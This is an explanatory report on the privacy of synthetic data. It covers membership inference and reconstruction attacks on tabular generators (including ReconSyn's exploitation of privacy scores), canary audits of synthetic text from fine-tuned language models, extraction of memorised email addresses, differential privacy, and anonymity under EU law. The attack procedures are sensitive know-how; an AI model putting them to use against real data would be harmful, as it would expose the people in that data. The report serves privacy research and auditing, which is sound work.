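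To score the attack, they fitted one set of generators to the original source data and another to a copy in which a random record replaced the target's. Both versions kept the records of every other unusual person, which answers much of Sarmin's objection.

In seven of the nine combinations, every file passed the distance check and both companion tests. In most combinations, the attack still reached an AUC of at least 0.6 (0.5 is guessing) for a substantial share of the targets, and at least 0.8 for some. In one combination, 12% of the files failed at least one test, but the attack did just as well on the files that passed, so the tests did not identify the riskier files.

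The most exposed person in these experiments was the only one in the Adult dataset with "Holland-Netherlands" as a native country. When CTGAN's training data included this record, 92% of the synthetic files contained someone from the Netherlands, compared with none when the record was left out. The distance check did not detect this because country is only one column among many. The synthetic records with that country were not the ones closest to the real person.

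Yao and colleagues also tested diffusion models, a newer kind of generator that builds records by gradually removing noise. All 20 of the resulting files passed the distance check. For most of those files, an attacker who had only generated data could still identify more than 5% of the people in the training data, and for some over 10%, without misidentifying any of the 200 non-members in each test.

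### Who the average leaves out

Suppose a hospital generates a synthetic file from the records of 1,000 patients. An attacker who tries to tell whether each patient was in the source is right 50% of the time for 990 of them, which is no better than chance, and 99% of the time for the other ten. His average accuracy is (990 × 0.50 + 10 × 0.99) / 1,000, or 50.5%. That figure alone would make the file look safe. Adding another 1,000 ordinary patients would lower the average to 50.2%, even if the ten remained just as exposed.

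Real results follow a similar but less tidy pattern. For one combination, the Adult dataset with a generator called BayNet, Yao and colleagues attacked all 1,000 people in the source instead of just the unusual ones. Every synthetic file had passed the privacy checks, yet the attack's AUC was at least 0.8 for 54 people. It was below 0.6 for about 800.

The people most exposed tend to be those with few others like them in the data, such as the patient with the highest charges or an unusually severe illness, or the only person from a particular country. Zhao and colleagues note that rare combinations of characteristics often belong to members of minority groups, and they cite studies of synthetic health data in which attacks succeeded more often on uncommon records. Synthesis protects people unequally, and it often gives the least protection to those whom exposure would harm most. Zhao and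 colleagues describe it as moving risk from typical people to unusual ones, which seems a little too strong, since publishing the real records would completely expose everyone's presence in the data.

Rarity also depends on the dataset. Someone from the Netherlands stands out in an American census extract but not in a Dutch one. A data holder cannot simply protect only the unusual-looking records, because the score Yao's team used to identify unusual people missed a significant share of the vulnerable ones.

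### How realistic is the attacker?

Many practitioners think that experiments like these exaggerate the danger. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, make the case in detail, although the attacks they review target classifiers and not synthetic tables. Their main complaint is that researchers usually test on equal numbers of members and non-members, whereas in life most of the people an attacker might wonder about were never in the data. If p is the share of candidates who are members, the share of accusations that are correct is

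precision = p × TPR / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR]

where TPR is the share of members the attack catches and FPR is the share of non-members it wrongly flags. Take an attack that catches 10% of members and flags 1% of non-members. With equal numbers of each, 91% of its accusations are right. If one candidate in ten is a member, the figure drops to 53%, and if one in a hundred is, to 9%. Jebreel and colleagues would count an attack as a real threat only if its precision reached 95% when one candidate in ten is a member.

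This is also relevant to the diffusion-model results. An attack that flags none of 200 non-members might still flag one of every few hundred, which would matter a great deal to an attacker sorting through thousands of candidates.

Jebreel and colleagues add that a person alleged to be in the source data can often plausibly deny it. A synthetic file containing a Dutch-born person suggests that someone Dutch-born was in the source, but many Dutch-born people live in the United States. To be sure it was the target, an attacker would have to know that no one else like them could have been sampled. The researchers conclude that an attacker can infer a private attribute with certainty only if the source data covers the entire population, in which case everyone is already known to be in it.

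In *Synthetic Data Disclosure Risk Assessment*, a literature review written at Statistics Canada, Yu (2025) observes that many published attacks assume access to the generator, while agencies usually release only the data. But Yu agrees that scores based on averages understate the risk to outliers.

Some of the assumptions matter less than they seem. *Synthetic is all you need* (2023) drops the requirement for a reference sample of real people. Computing time is not much of a barrier either. When Ganev and De Cristofaro ran shadow-model attacks with between 500 and 2,000 generators, each attack took between two hours and about five days. The deniability argument is weaker for a small clinic, which may have only one Dutch patient, than for a national sample. An attacker also doesn't need to be certain to do harm. If the records come from an addiction programme, an employer who is only fairly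 sure that someone was a patient there could still harm them.

Much of the disagreement comes from using one experiment for two purposes. A shadow-model attack on a hand-picked outlier probably overstates what a real intruder would manage. It is still a fair test of a company's claim that its file reveals nothing about any individual, because one clear exception refutes that claim. A company that wants to treat its duty of confidentiality as fulfilled is making something close to that claim.

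### The 2025 consensus framework

The expert panel convened by Pilgram and colleagues tried to settle how makers of synthetic data should measure these risks. After three rounds of voting, it agreed on ten recommendations, published in the journal *Patterns*, that give some support to each side. The panel advised against relying on similarity scores alone, but it also criticised the usual membership experiments.

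Researchers often justify a membership test by saying that an attacker who finds someone in, for example, a dataset of people with HIV learns that the person has HIV. But they usually draw both the members and the non-members in the test from people with HIV, so the attacker already knows the diagnosis and learns only who is in the dataset. To measure the danger they describe, the researchers would have to include people without HIV among the targets, and the attacker's success rate could then be very different.

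The panel also wants makers to report some scores alongside the score of a naive guess. The F1 score, a common measure that combines precision with the share of members identified, is misleading without that comparison. An attacker who calls everyone a member without opening the synthetic file scores 0.67 if half the population is in the source, but only 0.02 if 1% is. So a score of 0.5 would be unremarkable in the first case but alarming in the second.

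The panel advised makers to calculate risk for every record instead of choosing a "vulnerable" group of outliers in advance. A person with a rare combination of age and postcode but an ordinary diagnosis may be easy to recognise without being easy to learn about. The advice counts against the design of *Groundhog Day* and most of *The DCR Delusion*, but not against the experiment on all 1,000 people. Following it takes a lot of computation, since this kind of attack needs separate training for each target. Yao's team found it infeasible to test everyone in all nine combinations.

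The panel could not say how much risk is acceptable. Some researchers treat a relative F1 score of 0.2 as the limit for membership disclosure, but the panel agreed that this figure was uncertain. Two makers could therefore follow the framework exactly, get the same result, and reach opposite decisions about whether to release the file.

### Attacks on the generator

Yu's point that attackers rarely have the generator may hold for statistical agencies, but it is becoming less true of companies. According to Ganev and De Cristofaro's January 2026 paper, *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation*, companies once used a generator to make a single file and then discarded it. Many now let customers query the generator and produce as many files as they like, including custom files with, for example, extra records from a small group. Checking one file reveals little about the others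 the generator might produce, so Ganev and De Cristofaro argue that makers of synthetic data should assess the generator.

An attacker can sample repeatedly from the generator behind a synthetic table and look for an unusually specific record that keeps recurring, which may mean the generator has memorised a real person's data. An attacker who knows most of a person's record can try to infer the rest. The most serious attacks reconstruct whole records, and these can exploit the similarity check itself.

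Some companies show customers privacy scores for each synthetic file as evidence that it is safe. The scores come from comparing the file with the real source data, and Ganev and De Cristofaro found that an attacker can exploit this with two queries. The attacker gets the score for exact copies in a synthetic file, adds the target's record, and gets the score again. If the score changes, the target was in the source. In their tests, this took less than a second and was always right. An attacker who lacks one detail about a person can try each possible value to see which produces a match.

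The larger attack, ReconSyn, starts without a target. The attacker generates many synthetic tables and looks for sparse regions where outliers are likely to be. He then submits a candidate record to the privacy check along with, say, 100 copies of a common record whose distance he already knows, and uses the average distance the check returns to calculate the candidate's distance. He changes one column at a time, keeping whatever brings the candidate closer to a training record, until he reaches an exact match. Across five kinds of generator, ReconSyn recovered between 78% and 100% of the outliers in the training data, with no prior knowledge of that data.

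Differential privacy in the generator did not stop the attack, because the scores were still computed from the real records without added noise. The company could add noise to the scores too, but each new file would then use up some of the privacy budget, and unlimited files are a large part of what the company sells. The attack depends on access to the scores, so an agency that publishes one file and keeps its test results private is not exposed to it.

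### How often researchers verify privacy

Someone who has only the synthetic file can check very little about its privacy. They could train shadow models and guess who was in the source data, but only the data holder knows whether the guesses are right. The distance check also requires the real records. Readers therefore depend on what the makers report. Zhao and colleagues examined this reporting in their audit and found that few papers gave evidence for their privacy claims.

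Keyword searches covered about 18,200 papers accepted in 2024 and 2025 by the machine learning conferences ICML and NeurIPS and the language technology conference ACL. A paper counted as using synthetic data if it contained a phrase such as "synthetic dataset", or a weaker one such as "pseudo-labels" near a word like "data". It counted as invoking privacy if it used terms such as "anonymized", "GDPR" or "confidential". It counted as having verification if it mentioned a formal method such as differential privacy or an attack such as membership inference.

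This method is crude and can err in both directions. It counts even a passing mention of differential privacy as verification, so the true share of papers that verify anything may be even smaller. But NeurIPS requires ethics statements, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge largely explain why nearly every paper there used privacy language. Many of those papers probably did not claim that their synthetic data protected anyone. The results are therefore better evidence that verification is rare than of how many papers made a claim that needed it. The method did not count a distance check as verification, which seems right given what Yao's team found.

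The conferences' instructions to authors cover responsible data collection and legal compliance, but not how to support a claim that synthetic data protects privacy. Zhao and colleagues propose a minimum standard under which authors who make such a claim would name the attack it covers, state which risks remain, and provide at least one piece of evidence, such as a stated ε or the results of an attack. The standard would not apply to researchers who use synthetic data only to keep colleagues away from sensitive records, as long as they did not present the data as evidence of privacy.

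## Synthetic text made from private messages, with and without differential privacy

Private text is harder to protect than a table of records. A hospital can list the columns in its file and decide which ones are sensitive, but a message can contain anything, including a phone number, a diagnosis or a secret about somebody else. Companies that make keyboards and email software still want to train on messages, because published text is unlike what people write to their friends.

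Synthetic messages are one way to avoid the problem. A developer takes a language model already trained on public text, fine-tunes it (trains it a little further) on the private messages, and prompts it to write new ones.

### Planting records and looking for traces

Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, measured how much synthetic text reveals about the records used to produce it. They used three public datasets in place of private messages: about 43,000 excerpts from film reviews, 120,000 news articles and 100,000 records from a collection of sentence pairs. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an openly available language model, on each dataset, then prompted it with labels such as "positive" to generate as many synthetic texts as there were real ones.

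Before the fine-tuning, they wrote 1,000 artificial records, known as canaries, and flipped a coin for each to decide whether to plant it in the training data. In the main test, they planted 12 copies of each canary that went in. An auditor who saw only the synthetic text then had to work out which canaries the team had used:

1. Count how often each pair of neighbouring words occurs in the synthetic text, and use the counts to calculate how probable the canary is.
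2. Repeat the calculation on synthetic text from four reference generators, two of which had the canary in their training data.
3. Divide the first result by the average of the other four. A high ratio suggests that the canary was in the training data.

The division corrects for canaries that score well only because they contain common words. The auditor's best AUC was 0.74 for film reviews, 0.68 for news and 0.77 for sentence pairs. An auditor who could query the generator scored between 0.89 and almost 1, so the synthetic text revealed only part of what the generator had memorised. For the film reviews and the news, the team had to plant a canary 8 to 16 times as often to make it as detectable from the text as from the generator.

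The synthetic text hardly ever repeated a long stretch of a canary. In one film-review test, about 30 of a canary's 49 word pairs appeared somewhere in the synthetic text when the canary was in the training data, compared with about 28 when it was not. Eight-word sequences almost never appeared in either case, so a search for copied sentences would have found nothing. Comparing whole texts for similarity also worked less well than counting word pairs, much as the distance check missed leaks from synthetic tables.

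### Why fluent canaries leak more

People who audit language models often plant random strings, called canaries, in the training data because models memorise them distinctly. Meeus and colleagues found that random strings are a poor test of synthetic text. They varied the canaries' perplexity, which measures how improbable a language model finds a text. As perplexity rose, an auditor with access to the generator did better, while one with only the synthetic text eventually did no better than chance.

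This happens because a language model generates text one word at a time from the likely continuations. A model prompted for a film review will almost never start with a random string, so it never gets to the rest of the string, however well it has memorised it. A fluent canary starts like an ordinary review, so the model may well produce a similar opening and then continue with words it learned from the canary.

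The team therefore designed canaries with an ordinary opening and an improbable ending. For film reviews, an opening of 30 words raised the AUC to 0.76, compared with 0.67 for canaries with no ordinary opening and 0.74 for completely ordinary text. The improvement was smaller for news. Many sensitive messages probably also open with a routine greeting and then give an unusual name, number or piece of news.

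This audit was deliberately harsh. Few people send the same message 12 times, although email signatures and forwarded threads do repeat, and an outsider could not train reference generators on the rest of the private data. Even with these advantages, the auditor caught only about 10% of the completely ordinary film-review canaries while wrongly flagging 1% of the absent ones. At those rates, many accusations would be false if most candidates were never in the data. The experiment shows that synthetic text can leak, but a company can't use it to estimate how often an outsider could exploit the leak.

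### Personal data from earlier training

Fine-tuning a model on generated text may also expose people whose data the model saw long before. Akkus, Poorghaffar Aghdam and colleagues (2024), in *Generated Data with Fake Privacy*, tested this with Pythia, a family of language models whose original training data is public and includes a large collection of emails from the energy company Enron. They used the largest Pythia model in the study to continue the openings of about 2,200 Enron emails, then fine-tuned three smaller Pythia models on the results.

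To attack a model, the researchers gave it five names with email addresses, followed by a sixth name, and checked whether it produced the sixth person's address. They tried this on 1,000 test records before and after the fine-tuning. The number of successes rose from 36 to 52 for the smallest model, from 41 to 53 for the next and from 48 to 58 for the largest. The roughly 2,000 generated emails contained more than 60,000 pairs of names and addresses, and the researchers think this repetition made the models reproduce more of the pairs they had memorised in their original training.

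Another explanation is that the models got better at guessing. Akkus and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was at least 80% similar to the real address, so a model could succeed by learning that a company combines an initial with a surname. They also ran the test with invented names and addresses, including on a model whose original training data contained no emails. Successes still rose by about 40% with some prompts, although those models had little or nothing to recall. The team takes this as confirmation of the risk, but it seems at least as likely that the models had learned how people construct addresses. A correct guess could still harm someone, but it wouldn't mean that the model had leaked its training data.

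Possible leaks from a base model's original training data also complicate the formal guarantees. Maurya's *When Privacy Guarantees Meet Pre-Trained LLMs* describes synthetic financial text that was generated from public company filings with differential privacy, at an ε below 10, and still contained worrying leaks. These could have come from the filings or from the base model's original training data. A guarantee on the fine-tuning covers only the records used in it, so a developer who starts with somebody else's model can't promise anything about the people in that model's earlier training data.

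### Training with clipped gradients and noise

One way to get a guarantee is to limit how much the generator can learn from any single record. In ordinary training, software calculates a gradient for each example, which is the change to the model's parameters that would make the example more probable. It then averages the gradients over a batch and adjusts the model accordingly. The private version, called DP-SGD, changes the average:

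update = (1/B) · [ Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + N(0, σ²C²) ]

Here gᵢ is the gradient for training example i, ‖gᵢ‖ is its length and B is the batch size. The software shortens, or clips, any gradient longer than C, then adds random noise scaled by C and the noise multiplier σ.

Suppose the clipping limit C and the noise level σ are both 1, and a batch has 1,000 messages. One message contains a rare phone number and has a gradient of length 40. Clipping cuts this to 1, about the size of the noise in any one direction, so the number's effect is hard to distinguish from chance. If 500 other messages each push the model by 0.5 towards a common phrase such as "running late", their combined push is 250, which is far larger than the noise. The model therefore learns the phrase but is unlikely to learn the number. Training repeats this step thousands of times, and the developer adds up the privacy loss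 from every step to get the final ε.

After training a model with differential privacy, the developer can generate as much text as they like without using more of the privacy budget, although training it again on the same records would use more. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a guide written mostly by Google researchers, recommends this approach for the best synthetic text when a developer has enough private data and computing power. According to *Harnessing large-language models to generate private synthetic text* (2023), it works better when the developer trains only a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. This is probably because the noise added for privacy then affects fewer numbers.

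Meeus and colleagues repeated their attack on generators trained this way at ε = 8. The AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.48 for film reviews and from 0.65 to 0.52 for news, but they used canaries without a fluent opening, so they did not try their strongest attack. A classifier trained on the private synthetic reviews lost little accuracy, identifying sentiment correctly 91.6% of the time, compared with 91.5% for ordinary synthetic reviews and 92.3% for real ones. However, sentiment classification is an easy task that depends on common words, which noise hardly affects.

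### What ε allows an attacker to know

Pure differential privacy (δ = 0) limits an attacker's odds that a person's data was used:

odds after seeing the release ≤ e^ε × odds before

If the attacker starts with even odds, they can never be more than e^ε / (1 + e^ε) certain. The starting point makes a large difference:

| ε | Odds can grow by a factor of | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 1 in 1,000 |
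|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 0.27% |
| 4 | 55 | 98.2% | 5.2% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 75% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 96% |

At ε = 1, an attacker who knows little beforehand still knows little afterwards, but at ε = 10, the guarantee doesn't rule out an attacker going from a one-in-a-thousand suspicion to near certainty. DP-SGD has a δ above zero, so its limits are slightly looser.

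Known attacks may achieve far less than the proof allows. At ε = 8, the attack on the synthetic reviews did no better than chance. So when a company advertises ε = 8, the reassurance comes mostly from experiments like this one, even though the claim sounds mathematical.

### One message or one person

The protection a given ε provides depends heavily on the privacy unit, which is whatever the guarantee treats as one contribution. Suppose Dana mentions her pregnancy in ten messages, and a company trains a generator with ε = 1 for each message. The factor of 2.7 then applies ten times, so an attacker who starts with even odds about whether Dana's ten messages were in the data could in principle become 99.995% certain. If the company instead set ε = 1 for each person, the limit would be 73%, however many messages she wrote.

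To protect people instead of individual messages, a developer has to know who wrote each message, cap how much each person contributes and clip each person's combined effect on the model. This usually requires more noise or more people. The private generators in *The Canary's Echo* protected single records, but each planted canary had 12 copies. With ε = 8 for one record, the bound for all 12 copies is ε = 96, which is too loose to give meaningful protection. The attack still failed, but the proof did not guarantee that.

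Even a privacy guarantee for each person may not cover everything that person would want to keep private, because people's messages often contain information about others. If twenty of Dana's friends also write about her pregnancy, the generator could learn about it from their messages without violating the guarantee for any one of them. This is less of a problem with tables, where a person's information is usually in their own row.

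### Letting private messages vote

The other main approach leaves the language model untouched and uses the private data only to choose among texts the model has already generated. Researchers call it private evolution:

1. A public language model generates a large and varied set of messages without access to any private data.
2. Software converts these messages and the private ones into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that capture features such as topic and length.
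3. Each private message counts as a vote for the synthetic message with the closest embedding.
4. The developer adds noise to the vote totals, keeps the most popular messages, generates variations on them and repeats the process.

No private text reaches the language model, so a developer can use a commercial model they can't fine-tune. Each round of voting uses some of the privacy budget. The results also depend on the candidates, since people can't vote for kinds of message the model didn't produce. Google Research found that existing methods of this kind often need carefully hand-written starting prompts and make poor use of the private data. Its researchers proposed an alternative called CTCL, which uses a model with only 140 million parameters to avoid fine-tuning a very large one.

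In 2025, Apple described a voting system for email. Its staff generate synthetic messages such as "Would you like to play tennis tomorrow at 11:30AM?" and send the messages' embeddings to a small number of devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics. Each device compares the embeddings with a few recent emails and reports which is closest, but noise sometimes replaces the true answer. Apple then uses the most popular messages to generate training or test data for features such as email summaries. If the tennis message is popular, the next round might include one about soccer. Apple was using the method in beta software at the time and planned to extend it.

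Suppose, more simply, that each phone reports whether it holds a recent email about tennis. It gives the true answer 73% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise. Whatever the phone reports, the odds about its owner change by a factor of at most 73/27, or 2.7, so ε is 1. Someone who collects many of these reports can still work out the overall share:

true share = (reported share − 0.27) / (0.73 − 0.27)

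If 30% of phones hold such an email, about 41% will report one, and the formula converts that back to 30%. The estimate would typically be off by about one percentage point with 10,000 phones and about eleven with 100.

Apple states no ε for its email system. It says that for Genmoji, its tool for creating custom emoji, hundreds of people must use the same term before Apple can discover it, and that the same systems set the noise for emails. This threshold is useful information about rare phrases, but it doesn't replace a privacy budget. A phone that sent fresh answers at ε = 1 on ten different days would have a total ε of 10, and Apple does not say how often a device may answer.

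### Google's keyboard models

*Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) describes two ways Google uses synthetic text to improve Gboard, its phone keyboard. The simpler one uses none of Gboard users' typing, so the synthetic text can't breach their confidentiality. Google's staff prompt a language model trained on public text to turn an article into a phone conversation, or to imagine a chat with family. In *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications* (2024), using these conversations instead of ordinary web text for the first stage of training a small keyboard model raised the accuracy of next-word prediction by 22.8% in relative terms.

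The second stage does use their typing. In federated learning, each phone calculates an update to the model from its own data, and Google combines the updates from many phones. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024) dates the first formal privacy guarantees for these models to 2022. Xu and Zhang write that by July 2025, every production Gboard language model that Google had trained on user data had such a guarantee, with the user as the privacy unit, but they do not give the privacy budgets.

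Google also uses these small private models to improve synthetic text for its proofreading feature. A model scores each synthetic sentence on how closely it resembles real typing, and the score helps determine the sentence's weight in training. *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications* (2025) explains that the weights also depend on a few results from live tests of the product. As with Apple's votes, private data influences which synthetic texts Google uses but supplies none of the words.

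In September 2026, Google published privacy budgets for keyboard models in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a new training system and compares it with the old one on groups of 3.5 million devices. It measures privacy with zCDP, a relative of ε that is easier to add up over many training steps. The English model then in production had a budget of 0.641, compared with only 0.215 for the new model. People typed just as fast with the new model and changed its suggestions about as often. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

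A standard formula converts a zCDP budget, ρ, into ε:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ))

If δ is one in ten billion, dividing the zCDP budget by three cuts ε from about 8.3 to 4.7. At an ε of 4.7, an attacker who starts from even odds could become about 99% certain, but only in the rare cases in which the noise happens to hide very little. Because the noise in this method is Gaussian, the best attacker's overall success rate can also be calculated. From even odds, it is at most about 63% with the new budget and 71% with the old one.

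These limits apply to a single device, so someone who types on both a phone and a tablet has weaker protection. They also apply to one model at a time. If the same phone contributed to four models with a budget of 0.215 each, its total would be 0.86.

The new system also lets outsiders check more than before. Phones encrypt the typing data and upload it, and only approved programs running in secure hardware can decrypt it. Google publishes those programs in a public log, so anyone can read the code that clips the data and adds the noise. This is much better evidence than a company's own statement about ε, although Daly and colleagues acknowledge known security limitations in the hardware. So far they have used the system to train keyboard models, and they list generating synthetic data as a future use.

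### Who pays for the noise

Google had data from millions of English-language devices, so the Gboard result doesn't show that privacy is generally possible without trade-offs. In one experiment, the new system drew on 11.8 million uploads and scheduled them so that no device took part in more than 3 of 5,000 training rounds, compared with up to 8 under the old system. The old system would have needed almost twice as much noise to provide the same level of privacy.

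Few developers have that much data. The same noise does far more damage to a model trained on a few thousand people's messages, or to one for a language that few people write in. In a large dataset, the noise mostly removes whatever only a few people say. As intended, this protects the unusual people whom ordinary synthetic tables expose, but a model trained on the synthetic text may also work worse for them. An email assistant might learn how people reschedule a tennis match but not how they write about a rare disease, and its average accuracy would barely change.

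### Permission to use the messages

The proof behind a privacy guarantee is the same whether people volunteered their messages, failed to notice a setting or refused.

Apple and Google handle permission differently. In its current notice, dated 14 September 2026, Apple says it may collect data about overall trends, including about content that its AI features process, from people who have opted in to Device Analytics. They can turn the setting off at any time. Users of Gboard, Google's keyboard, can opt out of having their data used for training, according to Daly and colleagues. Many people never change a default setting, so an opt-out is weaker evidence than an opt-in that users agreed, even when the privacy budget is small.

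Even an opt-in leaves some questions open. Apple says that it does not use its users' private personal data to train its foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind its AI features. But it may train them on synthetic emails that it selected with the help of users' real ones. This is consistent with Apple's statement only if selecting the training text doesn't count as using the real emails for training. Apple can reasonably point out that it never receives the contents of those emails. Someone who objected to helping Apple build a product might still feel that their emails were used for that. If a device samples emails its owner has received, some of the senders will never have opted in.

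Some developers treat differential privacy as a reason to use data they would otherwise leave alone. Ponomareva and colleagues write that private synthetic data can "unlock the value of datasets" that privacy concerns had made inaccessible. One argument for this is that each person's data barely changes the result, so using it without asking takes almost nothing from them. But the model needs many people's messages, and the argument would apply equally to each of them, so a company could use it to justify overriding everyone's refusal.

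Differential privacy may have helped the team behind SwiftKey, Microsoft's phone keyboard, use newer typing data. *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025) reports that privacy rules such as the European Union's GDPR had limited the team to data from 2018 or earlier, which left its models out of date. The team then used differential privacy to train on newer data. It may have had separate grounds for using that data, such as users' consent, which differential privacy cannot supply.

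## When European and Utah law treat synthetic data as personal data

If a synthetic file does not count as personal data, privacy law generally does not require its holder to have a legal ground for using it or to inform the people whose data it was generated from. European and Utah law use different tests for whether it counts, so the same file can be personal data under one and not the other.

Suppose an online bookshop records the ages, sexes and home towns of its 20,000 customers, and the subjects of the books they buy. It fits a generator to these records, uses it to produce 20,000 synthetic customer records, and sells the synthetic records to a market research firm. One of the real customers, Marta, is 82 and lives in a small mountain town, where she is the shop's only customer over 80. She has bought several books about living with Parkinson's disease.

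### Personal data for one company but not another

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A person is identifiable if others are reasonably likely to use means that could identify them. It matters whose means count, because those available to the shop, the research firm and Marta's neighbours are very different.

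The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form, so nobody could connect a comment to its author without extra information. Several people complained that the SRB had never told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, agreed.

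The court summarised its reasoning in a press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025). It held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone. The comments might not be personal data for Deloitte if it had no realistic way to identify their authors. But the SRB's duty to inform people arose when it collected their comments, and it knew who they were then. It therefore had to tell them about Deloitte, even if Deloitte could not identify them. The case concerned the privacy regulation for EU institutions, but regulators apply the same reasoning to the GDPR.

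The bookshop's file might therefore be personal data for the shop but anonymous for the research firm. This would not hold if the firm only analysed the file on the shop's instructions, because the shop's position would then determine the file's status for both. It also would not hold if the firm was likely to pass the file to someone who could identify Marta, such as a data broker with her age and address.

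It is less clear whether the shop must name the firm to its customers, as the SRB should have named Deloitte. Deloitte received comments written by real people, whereas the firm receives records of invented customers. If the file is anonymous even for the shop, the shop is probably not sharing personal data. If it is anonymous only for the firm, the SRB judgment suggests that the shop must name the firm to its customers.

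### Three criteria for anonymity

In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted a draft test for deciding such cases. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a company can safely treat data as anonymous if it meets three criteria:

- No record isolation: the data contains no unique combination of values that relates to a single person.
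- No linkage: nobody can match a record to information about the same person in another dataset.
- No inference: nobody can use the data to draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about a person.

Data that fails one of these may still be anonymous, but the company must examine whether the failure would let someone identify a person. It can first ask whether anyone could do this in theory and, if so, whether the people likely to get hold of the data could do it in practice.

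A fully synthetic file has a good chance of meeting the first two criteria. A unique row matters only if it relates to a real person, and an invented customer has no entry in another company's database. The file could still fail if its generator copied training data. A partially synthetic file could also fail, because each of its rows belongs to a real customer.

The third criterion is harder to meet. Here the EDPB explicitly groups synthetic data with AI models as data that represents correlations in the original information "rather than that information itself". Someone who already knows a few facts about a person could query such data to learn more about them.

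An inference is specific if it concerns one identified or identifiable person. To be meaningful, it must be liable to affect that person's rights and interests and must rely on the data being tested, not on general knowledge or facts about the wider population. The EDPB gives the example of a bank whose old loan records show that people with certain characteristics often fail to repay. If the bank applies this pattern to a new applicant who was never in the records, it may refuse the loan, but the inference is not "meaningful" because it comes from a general pattern. The criterion therefore does not protect people outside the data whom a company judges by patterns in it.

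Membership inference can also violate the criterion. In another EDPB example, someone works out from a supposedly anonymous dataset that Alex belongs to a rowing club. Such an inference could harm a person if it revealed that they were a debt adviser's client, though it would hardly harm Marta if it revealed only that she buys books.

### Removing one customer's records

To apply the third criterion, the shop has to find out whether an inference about Marta relies on her records. Ideally it would trace how someone could draw the inference, but this may be impossible with a complex generator. The EDPB's alternative is to compare two versions of the file.

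Suppose the shop runs its whole process for making synthetic data twice, once on all its customer records and once on a copy without any data relating to Marta. It then tries to draw the same inference from each synthetic file. If the inference works equally well on both, it cannot depend on Marta's data, because the second file was made without it. If the inference works only on the file made from the full records, it relies on her records, and that file relates to her.

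Suppose a neighbour knows Marta's age and town and wants to know what she reads. In A(D) he finds four women over 80 from the town, three of whom have bought books about Parkinson's disease. In A(D′) he finds three women over 80 from the town, and none has bought such a book. Without Marta's record, the generator had no customer like her to learn from and imitated elderly customers from other places, so the neighbour's inference depended on her record being in D.

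Tom is a 35-year-old in a large city. About 30% of the synthetic men like him buy cookbooks, whether or not the shop includes his records. Someone may guess that Tom buys cookbooks, but they would be basing the guess on what other men buy.

One pair of files can mislead, because a generator draws different customers each time it runs. The three Parkinson's readers might have appeared by chance, or a generator that reveals Marta's purchases in most runs might not reveal them in this one. The shop would learn more by generating many files of each kind, as in a shadow-model attack, and counting how often the neighbour would reach his conclusion. The EDPB describes only a comparison of two versions, so a company could follow its wording and learn very little.

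### The comparison and differential privacy

Differential privacy also considers what changes when one person's records are removed. Suppose that 2% of the files generated without Marta's records would lead the neighbour to conclude that she buys books about Parkinson's disease, compared with 70% of those generated with them. If δ is zero, a differentially private process could produce this gap only if ε were at least 3.6. At ε = 1, the share with her records could not exceed 5.4%. A shop that used a small ε could therefore show that no inference relies heavily on any customer's records, without testing each customer. At ε = 10, the guarantee would allow the share with her records to reach 100%, so the shop would still have to run the comparison.

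Passing the EDPB's comparison proves much less, because each comparison covers only one dataset, one person and one conclusion. The shop could pass the comparison on Marta's medical reading but fail it on her books about bankruptcy, or on another customer it never tested.

The EDPB also sets no numerical limit like ε. In a footnote, it suggests that the inference should produce a significantly different belief, "on which an action could turn". This is sensible but hard to apply consistently, because an insurer sorting thousands of applicants might act on a rise from 2% to 5.4% when a neighbour probably would not.

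The EDPB's version is stricter in one respect, because it removes all data relating to the person, whoever supplied it. If Marta's daughter mentions her mother's illness in a book review, a per-user differential privacy guarantee would treat the review as the daughter's data, but the EDPB's D′ would leave it out.

A company that has deleted its source data cannot run the comparison, so the EDPB lets it argue instead that the inference could have come from general knowledge or from information about the wider population. The concession is reasonable, since regulators also want companies to delete data they no longer need, but it means accepting weaker evidence.

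### One exposed customer is enough

The EDPB would treat a dataset as anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for every person in it. If the method fails for a few people, the holder must treat the whole dataset as personal data unless it handles their records separately. If Marta alone were identifiable, all 20,000 synthetic customer records could therefore fall under the GDPR, even if the file had passed the usual distance check.

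However, not every successful attack would count. The EDPB imagines someone who uses a dataset to infer the salaries of everyone in a large organisation, but gets a reliable answer for only one employee and cannot tell which. The EDPB does not consider this a violation, because the attacker cannot pick out the employee with enough confidence to treat them differently. The same reasoning would apply to many membership attacks that do only slightly better than chance. It would be less likely to apply to the shop, because the file gives Marta's neighbour a particular reason to suspect her.

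The EDPB warns against relying on a lack of motivation to identify someone, which the shop would be doing if it argued that nobody will bother to look for Marta. Motivation is difficult to judge and can change. The EDPB's list of people who might identify someone includes neighbours, rogue employees, investigative journalists and criminals. It adds that most known techniques already run on ordinary hardware and that AI agents will probably make them even cheaper.

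A contract that forbids the research firm from identifying anyone would help the shop only a little. The EDPB generally assumes that people obey the law, but it does not treat a contractual ban as equivalent to a legal one, because the parties can revise or ignore it. An anonymous file can also become personal data again if new techniques or sources of information make identification likely, and whoever controls the file then becomes responsible for it.

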